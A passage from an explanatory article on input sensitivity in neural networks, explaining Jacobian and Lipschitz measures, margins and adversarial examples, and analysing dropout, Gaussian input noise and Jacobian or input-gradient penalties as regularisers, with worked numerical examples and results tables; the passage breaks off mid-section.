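# Dropout, Jacobian penalties and other regularisers as defences against input sensitivity in neural networks

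## Input sensitivity and how it is measured

Input sensitivity is the degree to which a neural network's output changes when its input changes slightly. A classifier needs some sensitivity, but it should not react to changes that make no difference to the correct answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered the pixels of correctly classified images by amounts people can hardly see, and got a wrong answer for every image and every network they tried.

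Several training methods already in use at the time looked like plausible remedies for input sensitivity. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations (the intermediate numbers inside a network) to zero during training and rescales the rest. Other methods add random noise to the inputs, keep the weights small, or penalise the network's derivatives directly. Researchers mostly adopted these methods to improve accuracy on new data, and mostly tried them on image classifiers. That leaves open whether they also make a network less sensitive to its inputs, and whether any of this holds for models that process text. Answering either question requires a definition of sensitivity precise enough to calculate with.

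### From an input to a loss

A classifier takes in a vector x, a list of numbers. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the list has 784 entries. The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a vector z = f(x) of raw scores called logits, one per class, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

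Training requires labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is. An optimisation algorithm changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set.

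Many settings of the weights fit the same training set about equally well. A regulariser is anything added to training that favours some of these settings over others. Often it is an explicit term, so that training minimises

loss + λR

where R might be the sum of the squared weights (weight decay) or the size of the network's derivatives (a Jacobian penalty), and λ controls how much R counts against the loss.

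### The Jacobian and its two norms

Add a small perturbation e to the input. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, start from the first-order expansion of the network around x:

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + J(x)e

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row c and column i is the derivative of logit c with respect to input i. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the size of e. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact if e is too small to switch any unit on or off, because the network is linear between switches.

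A minimal example is a linear model with two inputs and two logits, z = Wx, where W has the rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1). The derivatives of the logits are the weights, so the Jacobian J equals W at every input. A step of 0.1 along the first input moves the logits by (0.3, −0.1), a distance of 0.316. The same step along the second input moves them by (−0.1, 0.1), a distance of 0.141. Sensitivity therefore depends on the direction of the step, and any single measure of it has to summarise over directions.

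The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For W the sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the norm is about 3.46. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) derive its connection to average sensitivity in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. If the entries of e are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the cross terms between different inputs vanish in expectation, and the expected squared output change is σ² times the squared Frobenius norm. For a step of fixed length r in a random direction, each of the d entries of e has a mean square of r²/d, which replaces σ². For W and a step of 0.1, the mean squared change is 0.01 × 12 / 2 = 0.06, so the root-mean-square change is about 0.245.

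The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. W stretches vectors along one direction by 2 + √2, about 3.41, and along the perpendicular direction by 2 − √2, about 0.59. Its spectral norm is therefore about 3.41, and a step of length 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.341, which happens along (0.92, −0.38). The same step along (0.38, 0.92) moves the output by only 0.059. The squares of the two stretch factors again add up to 12, the square of the Frobenius norm, which combines both factors instead of using only the larger one.

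The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, which is why 3.46 is larger than 3.41 here. It becomes an average sensitivity only after division by √d. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) states the general inequality that the Frobenius norm lies between the spectral norm and √r times the spectral norm, where r is now the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions it does not map to zero. A low Frobenius norm therefore guarantees a low spectral norm, so penalising the Frobenius norm may also limit the worst case.

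With two inputs, the worst step changes the output only 1.4 times as much as a typical one, but with many inputs the ratio can be much larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why with a single linear unit. If n weights have average magnitude m, and every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the unit's output rises by εmn. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is only εm√n when the weights are all about the same size. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, the coordinated change is 28 times the random one, although each pixel moves by the same amount in both cases.

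### Local measures, the Lipschitz constant and the margin

The Jacobian and both its norms are local, meaning that they are evaluated at one input x, and the Jacobian generally differs between inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a function as K-Lipschitz if, for any pair of inputs, the distance between the outputs is at most K times the distance between the inputs. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, which is global because it applies to every pair of inputs.

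*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) connects the local and global measures. The change in output between two inputs equals the Jacobian, averaged along the straight line joining them, times the difference between the inputs. The averaged Jacobian's spectral norm cannot exceed the largest spectral norm on the line, so the largest spectral norm anywhere in the input space bounds the change in output per unit of change in input. In the linear example, the spectral norm is 3.41 everywhere, so the local and global measures are equal. A ReLU network has many linear regions, each with its own Jacobian, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among them.

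Searching all those regions is infeasible in a network of realistic size, and Jukić and Šnajder note that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Bounds take less computation. For a ReLU network, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound, which *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) describes as loose. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a lower bound by looking only at the neighbourhood of real data.

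Measuring sensitivity only on real data can change the result a good deal. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of a digit classifier along closed curves through the input space and found that it dropped sharply wherever a curve came near training images. A network that is fairly stable on actual digits may therefore have a large global Lipschitz constant because of its behaviour on meaningless pixel patterns.

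These quantities are not enough to determine whether the predicted class changes, which also depends on the margin. The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction becomes a different class. In the example, the input x = (1, 1) has logits (2, 0), so the network predicts the first class. The two logits are equal wherever 4x₁ = 2x₂, and the nearest such point to x is (0.6, 1.2), so the margin is 0.447.

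Sokolić and colleagues bound the margin from below without locating the boundary: divide the distance to a tie, measured among the outputs, by the largest spectral norm near the input. Here the logits (2, 0) lie 2/√2 = 1.41 from the nearest tie, and 1.41 / 3.41 = 0.414, safely below the true 0.447. (Their printed formula multiplies the gap between the logits by √2 where the geometry calls for division. With multiplication the bound would come out at 0.83 in this example, which is false.)

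The division also shows that a small Jacobian is evidence of robustness only relative to the gap between the logits. Multiplying every weight in W by 0.1 reduces both norms, the Lipschitz constant and the logits tenfold, but the boundary does not move and the margin is still 0.447.

### Noise, natural variation and adversarial examples

A perturbation is any change made to an input, and its origin matters as much as its size. Random noise moves each pixel value up or down by chance, regardless of the network. Natural variation occurs in real data, such as a digit written by another person or an object shifted slightly to the left. These changes need not be small in the sense used above. Szegedy and colleagues point out that views of one object from different angles can lie far apart in pixel space, so we may learn little about one view from the derivative at another.

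An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly changed to make a model make a mistake. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term, found theirs by searching for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong class. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one.

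The 2013 experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show how much more adversarial changes can reduce accuracy than random noise does. With pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits barely legible, but accuracy was still 51%.

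Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, quantified this gap. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, reaching it in a random direction takes about √d times the shortest distance, and for the ImageNet photographs they used, √d is about 400. If an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which on a photograph may still be invisible. In tests on four image networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the measured distances averaged within 10% of the prediction. The case of pure random noise, m = 1, relies more on the theory, whose constants are also looser there, but robustness to random noise is still weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

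At each step of adversarial training, an attack algorithm perturbs the training inputs within a set limit to raise the loss. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs.

### Tokens and embeddings

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses a table to replace each token with a vector of numbers, called the token's embedding, and the later layers work on these vectors. If the model generates text, it ends by giving every token in the vocabulary a logit, which is a score for how likely that token is to come next.

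Text is discrete, so a language model's output has no derivative with respect to a token. Embeddings are ordinary vectors, so the Jacobian can be taken with respect to them instead, and Jukić and Šnajder treat them as the input when they measure and penalise sensitivity in language models.

### Robustness and generalisation

Robustness means that the output stays stable under perturbation. Generalisation means accuracy on new, clean data, which researchers estimate with a held-out test set. Some papers instead report the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. A network can have either property without the other. For example, a network that returns the same logits for every image has a Jacobian of zero and is perfectly stable, but it is right only a tenth of the time on ten equally common classes.

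In the 2013 experiments, smaller adversarial perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate of two digit classifiers. A linear classifier with very strong weight decay had a test error of 20%, and perturbations had to average 0.14 per pixel to make it misclassify every training image. A network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.54%, but perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel were enough.

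Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in sensitivity. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with no regulariser, with weight decay, with dropout, with a Jacobian penalty, and with all three regularisers together. Test accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.2%, while the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian ranged from 32.9 down to 1.1.

Many studies of regularisers measure only generalisation, but there is some reason to expect networks that generalise better to be less sensitive to their inputs. Novak and colleagues trained thousands of networks on four image datasets and found that a smaller Jacobian norm correlated with a smaller generalisation gap. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that dropout lowers both test loss and sensitivity to random input perturbations.

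Both findings concern average sensitivity, and Novak and colleagues distinguish theirs from work on adversarial examples. They used the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities because they found the Jacobian of the logits less predictive. But when a network is confident, its probabilities change little with the input. In the two-by-two example, moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) cuts the derivatives of the probabilities about fortyfold, while the Jacobian of the logits is W at both points. A confident mistake can therefore look very stable by this measure, and Novak and colleagues found misclassified images whose Jacobian norm was many orders of magnitude smaller than that of correctly classified ones.

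## Dropout and random noise as penalties on sensitivity

Dropout and input noise both disturb the network at random during training, and the optimiser lowers the loss of the disturbed network. Averaged over the disturbances, this loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, although neither method adds one explicitly. For small disturbances, the penalty is a weighted sum of squared derivatives. The methods differ in which derivatives they penalise and how heavily, which affects how much they can reduce input sensitivity.

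### How dropout works

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, in which a large network does much better on its training examples than on new ones. For each training example, the algorithm sets each hidden unit's activation to zero with probability 0.5. It computes the loss with the remaining units, updates the weights, and makes a new random choice for the next example. At test time all the units are active, about twice as many as in training, so Hinton and colleagues halved the weights leading out of each one.

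Dropout now usually rescales activations during training. With dropout probability δ, an activation h becomes 0 with probability δ and h/(1 − δ) otherwise. Its average is still h, so the full network needs no correction at test time.

Hinton and colleagues attributed the benefit of dropout to reduced co-adaptation. In an ordinary network, a hidden unit may be useful only in combination with several specific others, for example because it corrects their mistakes. Such combinations can fit a small training set almost perfectly and still fail on new examples. Because dropout can remove any of the other units during training, a unit has to be useful in many different combinations. As evidence, Hinton and colleagues displayed 100 random first-layer features from each of two digit classifiers, one trained with dropout and one without. The features learned with dropout looked like pen strokes, and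 the others were hard to interpret.

They also described dropout as a computationally efficient way of averaging many networks. A layer of N hidden units contains 2ᴺ possible subnetworks, and training picks one of them at random for each example. Because the subnetworks share their weights, an update to one changes many others. After training, the full network with halved weights is used in place of their average. With a single hidden layer and a softmax output, the full network's probabilities are exactly the geometric mean of those from all 2ᴺ subnetworks, rescaled to add up to 1. In deeper networks, this is an approximation.

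The best published result on MNIST for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Dropout on the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110. Part of the gain may have come from a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights, which allowed much faster learning early in training. On ImageNet, both networks had the cap, so the comparison better isolates the effect of dropout, which lowered the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4% when used in one layer.

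These results all concern generalisation. Hinton and colleagues come closest to discussing robustness when they compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of co-adapted genes and so makes a small change in the environment less likely to cause a large loss of fitness.

### Gaussian noise on the inputs

The mathematics for expressing random noise as a penalty predates dropout. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) analysed a network trained on slightly noisy inputs. A Tikhonov regulariser penalises the squared derivatives of a function. Bishop's main case uses the squared-error loss, ½ Σₖ (yₖ − tₖ)², where yₖ is output k and tₖ is its target value.

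Let the noise e have independent entries with mean zero and variance σ². To second order, output k becomes

yₖ(x + e) ≈ yₖ + Σᵢ eᵢ ∂yₖ/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢeⱼ ∂²yₖ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Substitute this into the loss and average over the noise. Every term with a single eᵢ averages to zero. The product eᵢeⱼ also averages to zero, unless i and j are the same, in which case it averages to σ². To order σ², the noise therefore adds

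(σ²/2) Σₖ Σᵢ [(∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)² + (yₖ − tₖ) ∂²yₖ/∂xᵢ²]

(Bishop prints an additional ½ in front of the second-derivative term. It should not be there, but his conclusion does not depend on it.)

The second-derivative term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop shows that it drops out at the minimum, provided that the network is flexible enough and has plenty of data. The best output for an input is then the average target for that input, plus a correction of order σ². The individual errors yₖ − tₖ may be large, but their average is only of order σ². Since the whole term already carries a factor of σ², its contribution is of order σ⁴, which is negligible for small noise. What remains is

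(σ²/2) × (squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian)

averaged over the data. This is half the expected squared output change under the same noise. For the two-by-two matrix W of the previous section and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is ½ × 0.01 × 12 = 0.06. A linear model has no second derivatives and its Jacobian is its weight matrix, so in that case input noise is exactly equivalent to weight decay.

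Gaussian noise thus penalises average input sensitivity, and through the Frobenius norm it also puts some limit on sensitivity in the worst direction. But σ² sets the strength of the penalty, so strengthening it requires more noise, which eventually invalidates the expansion. Bishop pointed out that one can minimise the penalty directly instead. His technical report *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) recommended explicit regularisation over training with noise for most practical applications.

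Cross-entropy changes the weighting. Bishop considered outputs that are each a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the logit. The penalty then weights the squared derivatives of p by 1/(p(1 − p)). Since the derivative of p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit, this is the same as weighting the squared derivatives of the logit by p(1 − p). That weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so small input noise barely penalises even a steep logit when the prediction is confident.

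### Dropout in logistic regression

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, applied the same kind of expansion to dropout. They studied models without hidden layers, where dropout removes input features. Logistic regression computes a single logit s = Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ and from it the probability p of class 1. The weights βⱼ are again the model's Jacobian.

For a label y of 0 or 1, the loss is log(1 + eˢ) − ys. Dropout leaves the average of s unchanged, so the average of ys does not change either. The penalty therefore comes entirely from log(1 + eˢ) and does not depend on the label. It is never negative, because log(1 + eˢ) curves upwards, so random variation in s can only raise its average.

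The second derivative of log(1 + eˢ) is p(1 − p), so to second order the penalty is ½ p(1 − p) times the variance of s. Dropout multiplies each feature by either 0 or 1/(1 − δ). This factor has a mean of 1, a mean square of 1/(1 − δ), and hence a variance of δ/(1 − δ). Adding up the features and the training examples, which carry the index i, gives

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² βⱼ²

(Wager and colleagues also print the variance of s separately, with a stray ½ in front. Their formula for the penalty is correct.)

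For one example with x = (1, 2), β = (1, 0.5) and δ = 0.5, each feature contributes 1 to the logit, so s = 2 and p = 0.88. Dropout either removes or doubles each contribution, so the logit becomes 0, 2, 2 or 4 with equal probability. The average of log(1 + eˢ) over the four cases is 2.241, compared with 2.127 without dropout, so the exact penalty is 0.114. In the approximation, p(1 − p) is 0.105 and the variance of s is 2, so the approximate penalty is ½ × 0.105 × 2 = 0.105.

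The approximation is less accurate when the model is more confident. If both weights are three times as large, the logit is 6 and p is 0.998. The approximate penalty falls to 0.022, but the exact one rises to 0.172. Nearly all of the exact penalty comes from the one case in four in which dropout removes both features, so the predicted probability is 0.5. Wager and colleagues also found that the approximation tends to be too low for very confident predictions. On a newsgroup classification task with 22,000 features and 1,000 examples, it was accurate for most of training and became slightly less accurate near the end.

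Even the exact penalty does little to discourage larger weights here. Tripling the weights makes the logit three times as sensitive to the input but raises the dropout penalty by only 50%. A weight-decay penalty would become nine times as large.

*The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk, 2021) shows that, for linear regression, multiplying features by any independent random factors with a mean of 1 and the same variance produces the same penalty. Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 and the same variance as dropout therefore has the same average effect, without setting features to zero. The penalty formula is exact in this setting.

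### Why rare features escape the penalty

Weight decay penalises βⱼ² regardless of the data. In logistic regression, Gaussian input noise gives the penalty ½σ² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ βⱼ², which has the same coefficient for every weight. The dropout penalty multiplies βⱼ² by xᵢⱼ², so an example without feature j adds nothing to the penalty on βⱼ, since dropping a feature that is already zero has no effect.

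This matters for text classifiers whose features are words, because most words are absent from most documents. Suppose one word occurs in 10 of 1,000 documents and another in all 1,000, with x = 1 wherever a word occurs. If the predictions are equally confident in every document, a weight on the rare word incurs a hundredth of the penalty that an equal weight on the common word does. If p is 0.99 in the documents with the rare word and 0.5 in the rest, it incurs about 1/2,500 of the penalty.

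Wager and colleagues conclude that dropout should be better than weight decay at learning weights for rare but informative features, provided that each such feature occurs together with others that support the same prediction, so that the model is confident whenever the feature is present. They call these features "positively co-adapted", which seems to conflict with the original idea that dropout works by preventing co-adaptation.

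Wager and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with 50 informative features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always present. All the features had the same expected mean square, so differences in scale could not explain the result. With 75 training examples, accuracy on test cases that contained informative features was 66% with weight decay and 73% with dropout. Accuracy over all test cases was lower, at 53% and 55%, because most of them contained no informative feature. On IMDB film reviews, dropout raised accuracy from 87.14% to 88.70%. The penalty does not depend on labels, so they could also estimate it on unlabelled reviews, which raised accuracy to 89.21%.

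The same effect that helps accuracy here may not improve robustness at all. If a rare word has a large weight, adding it to a document changes the logit a great deal. Dropout removes words and scales up the remaining ones but never adds new ones, so the penalty on a document that lacks the rare word does not measure the effect of inserting it.

### Dropout inside a deep network

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extended the analysis to networks with hidden layers. Let h be the activations of a hidden layer, and let the rest of the network compute the logits from h. Dropout changes activation hₖ by −hₖ with probability δ and by hₖδ/(1 − δ) otherwise. The change has a mean of zero and a variance of hₖ²δ/(1 − δ). (Wei and colleagues use q for the dropout probability and print the ratio as q/(q − 1), which would make the variance negative.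 The correct ratio is q/(1 − q).)

To second order, the average increase in the loss is half the sum, over all k, of this variance times the second derivative of the loss with respect to hₖ. By the chain rule, that second derivative has two parts. One is (JᵀHJ)ₖₖ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to h, and H is the loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The other part contains the second derivatives of the logits with respect to hₖ. Like the corresponding term in Bishop's derivation, it can be negative. Wei and colleagues leave it out for that reason, and because earlier work had found it less important. The penalty for one layer is then

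½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σₖ hₖ² (JᵀHJ)ₖₖ

If dropout acts on several layers, each adds a sum of this form. With two classes and the input features in place of h, the formula reduces to the one for logistic regression.

For cross-entropy, H has diagonal entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and off-diagonal entries −pᵢpⱼ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. So (JᵀHJ)ₖₖ is the variance of the logits' derivatives with respect to hₖ, weighted by the predicted class probabilities. If raising hₖ raises every logit equally, the probabilities do not change and the variance is zero. A class with a predicted probability near zero contributes almost nothing, even if its logit is very sensitive to hₖ.

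Wei and colleagues argue that an expansion for small changes can still apply when dropout removes entire activations, because the next layer adds up many activations and the random changes partly cancel. If d activations make equal contributions of the same sign and the dropout rate δ is 0.5, the noise in their sum is smaller than the sum by a factor of about √d. In a test on a language model with the same dropout rate, dropout raised the average training loss by 0.053, and the formula accounted for more than 80% of the increase.

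The formula penalises sensitivity to changes in a hidden layer, so a network can keep the penalty small while remaining very sensitive to its input. Consider two hidden units with the same single input x, where one computes max(0, x) and the other max(0, 100x − 99). At x = 1 both have an activation of 1, so if the later layers use them identically, they add the same amount to the dropout penalty. But if x falls to 0.99, the first unit's activation falls to 0.99 and the second's to 0. The input Jacobian is the hidden-layer Jacobian multiplied by the derivatives of the earlier layers, and dropout on this layer does not penalise those derivatives. Dropout on the input, or on a language model's embeddings, adds a term that covers the whole network. But that term has the squared size of each input entry as a factor, so it hardly penalises sensitivity to an entry near zero.

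### The effect of noisy updates

For each example, training draws one random choice of units to remove, called a mask, instead of averaging over all possible masks. Each weight update therefore deviates at random from the update that the averaged loss would give. Wei and colleagues call the penalty the explicit effect of dropout and the consequences of these random deviations the implicit effect.

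To separate the two, they computed each update from the average loss over k masks. The expected loss, including the penalty, is the same for every k, but the variance of the random deviations is k times smaller. If only the penalty mattered, changing k would not affect the results.

They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that process text one token at a time, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, on held-out validation text. A perplexity of 74 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 74 tokens. Ordinary dropout, which uses one mask, reached 73.76. Perplexity rose to 83.82 with 8 masks and 89.12 with 32, both still much better than the 122.16 without regularisation.

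Wei and colleagues then reintroduced the noise. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights under two independent masks, and added a scaled copy of the difference to each update. The difference averages to zero, so it does not change the penalty, and the scaling restores the variance of ordinary dropout. Adding this noise recovered the performance of ordinary dropout.

Wei and colleagues also derived a formula for the noise. The first-order term of the expansion, the gradient of the loss with respect to h times the random change in h, averages to zero, so it drops out of the penalty but still affects individual updates. Its derivative with respect to the weights gives the approximate noise, and adding that to training with 8 masks reduced perplexity from 83.82 to 74.49. Why such noise improves predictions on new text is less clear, and they leave a precise explanation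 to future work.

### Replacing dropout in language models

Wei and colleagues had formulas for both effects, so they could train without dropout and add the penalty, the noise or both. The table gives their best validation perplexities on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, which has about 2.1 million tokens. The validation text was not perturbed, so these figures measure how well each model predicts clean text and are not evidence about robustness.

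| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Penalty with the identity in place of the loss Hessian, tuned | 108.76 | – |
| Explicit penalty | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Dropout | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Explicit penalty plus noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |

On the Penn Treebank, the explicit penalty alone achieves 78% of dropout's improvement over no regularisation. Adding the noise closes the gap, and on WikiText-2 the combination is clearly better than dropout. This is good evidence that the derivation captures most of what dropout does in these models, although the penalty tested was twice as strong as the derived one. For a dropout probability δ of 0.4, Wei and colleagues multiplied the penalty by δ/(1 − δ), or 2/3, instead of the derived 1/3. The doubled strength may partly explain why the explicit penalty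 beats dropout with 32 masks, which should have nearly the same explicit effect and little of the noise.

The row with the identity matrix tests whether the loss Hessian H matters. Replacing H with the identity turns (JᵀHJ)ₖₖ into the sum of squared derivatives of all the logits with respect to hₖ. The resulting penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the hidden-layer Jacobian, except that each unit's term is weighted by hₖ². Even after thorough tuning, perplexity was 108.76, only slightly better than with weight decay.

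Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are implausible at any point in a text. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit has a derivative of 10 with respect to some activation. With the identity, this adds 100 to the sum for that activation. With the loss Hessian, it adds about 0.0001 if the other logits do not depend on the activation. Much of the identity version's penalty therefore falls on logits that have no practical effect on the prediction. It may still have made the model less sensitive, which perplexity does not measure.

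Wei and colleagues also tried a substitute for the Hessian that takes less computation, built from the gradient of the loss for the correct token. When tuned and used alone, it reached a perplexity of 84.06 on the Penn Treebank, about the same as the explicit penalty. With the noise added, it reached 79.54, much worse than the 72.99 reached with the Hessian and noise.

Noisy updates matter more when there is less data. Wei and colleagues trained Transformer-XL, a transformer language model, on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens. Perplexity was 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with dropout and 24.12 with the explicit penalty alone, so the penalty achieved 88% of dropout's improvement. Averaging over more masks no longer did any harm, with a perplexity of 23.13 for two masks and 23.14 for four. When they cut the dataset to a fifth of its size, four masks were again worse than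 one, at 47.40 against 46.05.

A second architecture, the quasi-recurrent network, gave the same result on the full dataset. Its perplexity improved from 34.24 with one mask to 32.74 with four, which suggests that the result depends on the size of the dataset rather than the architecture.

Computing the penalty directly also takes longer than sampling masks. Training with the explicit penalty was about three times slower than with dropout, and when the noise was also added, each step took seven to eight times as long.

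## Penalties on the Jacobian and on input gradients

A training method can explicitly add squared derivatives to the loss, as Bishop recommended, instead of disturbing the network at random. The main difficulties are choosing which derivatives to penalise and computing the penalty efficiently.

### From double backpropagation to the input Jacobian

The earliest such penalty that Hoffman and colleagues know of is double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published in 1991. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing a network's derivatives, working backwards from the loss layer by layer. Drucker and LeCun added the squared length of the input gradient to the loss to improve generalisation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) recounts Drucker and LeCun's argument that a classifier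 slightly less sensitive to its input should do better on new data.

In 2011, Salah Rifai and colleagues used a related penalty in the contractive autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to encode an input and then reconstruct it from the code. They penalised the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the code with respect to the input.

In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed penalising a classifier's whole input Jacobian as a defence against adversarial examples. Training with this penalty requires its derivatives with respect to the weights, which were difficult to compute, so they instead penalised each layer's Jacobian with respect to that layer's own input. The input Jacobian is the product of these layer-wise Jacobians, so making all of them small makes it small. But the product can also be small when the factors are large, because a later layer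 can cancel an earlier layer's strong response to a feature. The layer-wise penalty is then large even though the response doesn't affect the output. Hoffman and colleagues note that the layer-wise penalty restricts the network more than a penalty on the input Jacobian does. They cite later work in which the layer-wise penalty reduced accuracy on clean images and barely improved robustness.

Ororbia, Giles and Kifer (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, provided a deterministic, backpropagation-style algorithm for training with a wide range of gradient penalties. Sokolić and colleagues derived their penalty on the input Jacobian from their bound on the margin. The bound contains the Jacobian's spectral norm, but penalising that would require a singular value decomposition for every image, so they used the Frobenius norm instead.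 The Frobenius norm still takes one backward pass per class, so for their largest networks they picked one output at random for each image and penalised its derivatives with respect to a layer's input, treating that input as fixed.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added the penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training, so that it could improve existing networks. They also tried penalising the derivatives of the last hidden layers with respect to the input, much as Rifai and colleagues had done, but the resulting networks were generally less robust than those trained with a penalty on the derivatives of the logits.

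In 2017, Dániel Varga and colleagues used random projections to avoid a separate computation for each class. Hoffman and colleagues used the same method in 2019, analysed its error, and tested the resulting networks against noise and adversarial attacks.

### What each penalty measures

Penalties on the loss gradient and on the logit Jacobian can differ greatly for the same network. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit c is p_c − y_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

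g = Jᵀ(p − y)

The input gradient g depends on the label and on how wrong the prediction is. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so g is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers all the logits by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the prediction either, but the logit Jacobian still includes it.

A cross-Lipschitz penalty avoids this by penalising differences between the logits' gradients. In the form that Jakubovitz and Giryes give, it sums the squared distance between every two rows of J, counting each pair in both orders. With C classes, this sum equals 2C times the squared Frobenius norm of J after subtracting the average row from each row.

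The table compares the penalties for the two-by-two model W from the first section, before multiplication by λ. The model predicts the first class in every column, with a probability of 0.88 at (1, 1) and 0.998 at (3, 3).

| Penalty | x = (1, 1), prediction correct | x = (3, 3), prediction correct | x = (3, 3), prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the input gradient | 0.28 | 0.00012 | 19.9 |
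| Squared Frobenius norm, logit Jacobian | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Squared Frobenius norm, probability Jacobian | 0.44 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The input-gradient penalty is close to zero for confident correct predictions and largest for confident mistakes. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, consider this an advantage, because the penalty does not over-regularise examples the network already handles well. But a network can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Tripling every weight in W cuts the input-gradient penalty at (1, 1) from 0.28 to 0.0011 without changing the margin, while the logit penalty rises ninefold, to 108. A network could reduce the logit penalty by shrinking all its logits, but cross-entropy discourages this because smaller logits make correct predictions less confident.

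Sokolić and colleagues penalise the probability Jacobian, which is tiny for any confident prediction, right or wrong. Jakubovitz and Giryes use the logit Jacobian, as do Hoffman and colleagues, and cite work in which penalising the logits instead of the probabilities led to better generalisation.

They also relate it to the margin. To first order, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. At (1, 1) the gap is 2 and the difference is (4, −2), so the distance is 2/√20 = 0.447, which is exact for a linear model. The difference is never longer than √2 times the Frobenius norm of J, so the distance is at least

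gap / (√2 × Frobenius norm)

or 0.408 in this example. In a nonlinear network the Jacobian changes between the input and the boundary, so this is an estimate and not a guarantee.

### The training objective and its second derivatives

For each small batch of training images, Hoffman and colleagues minimise

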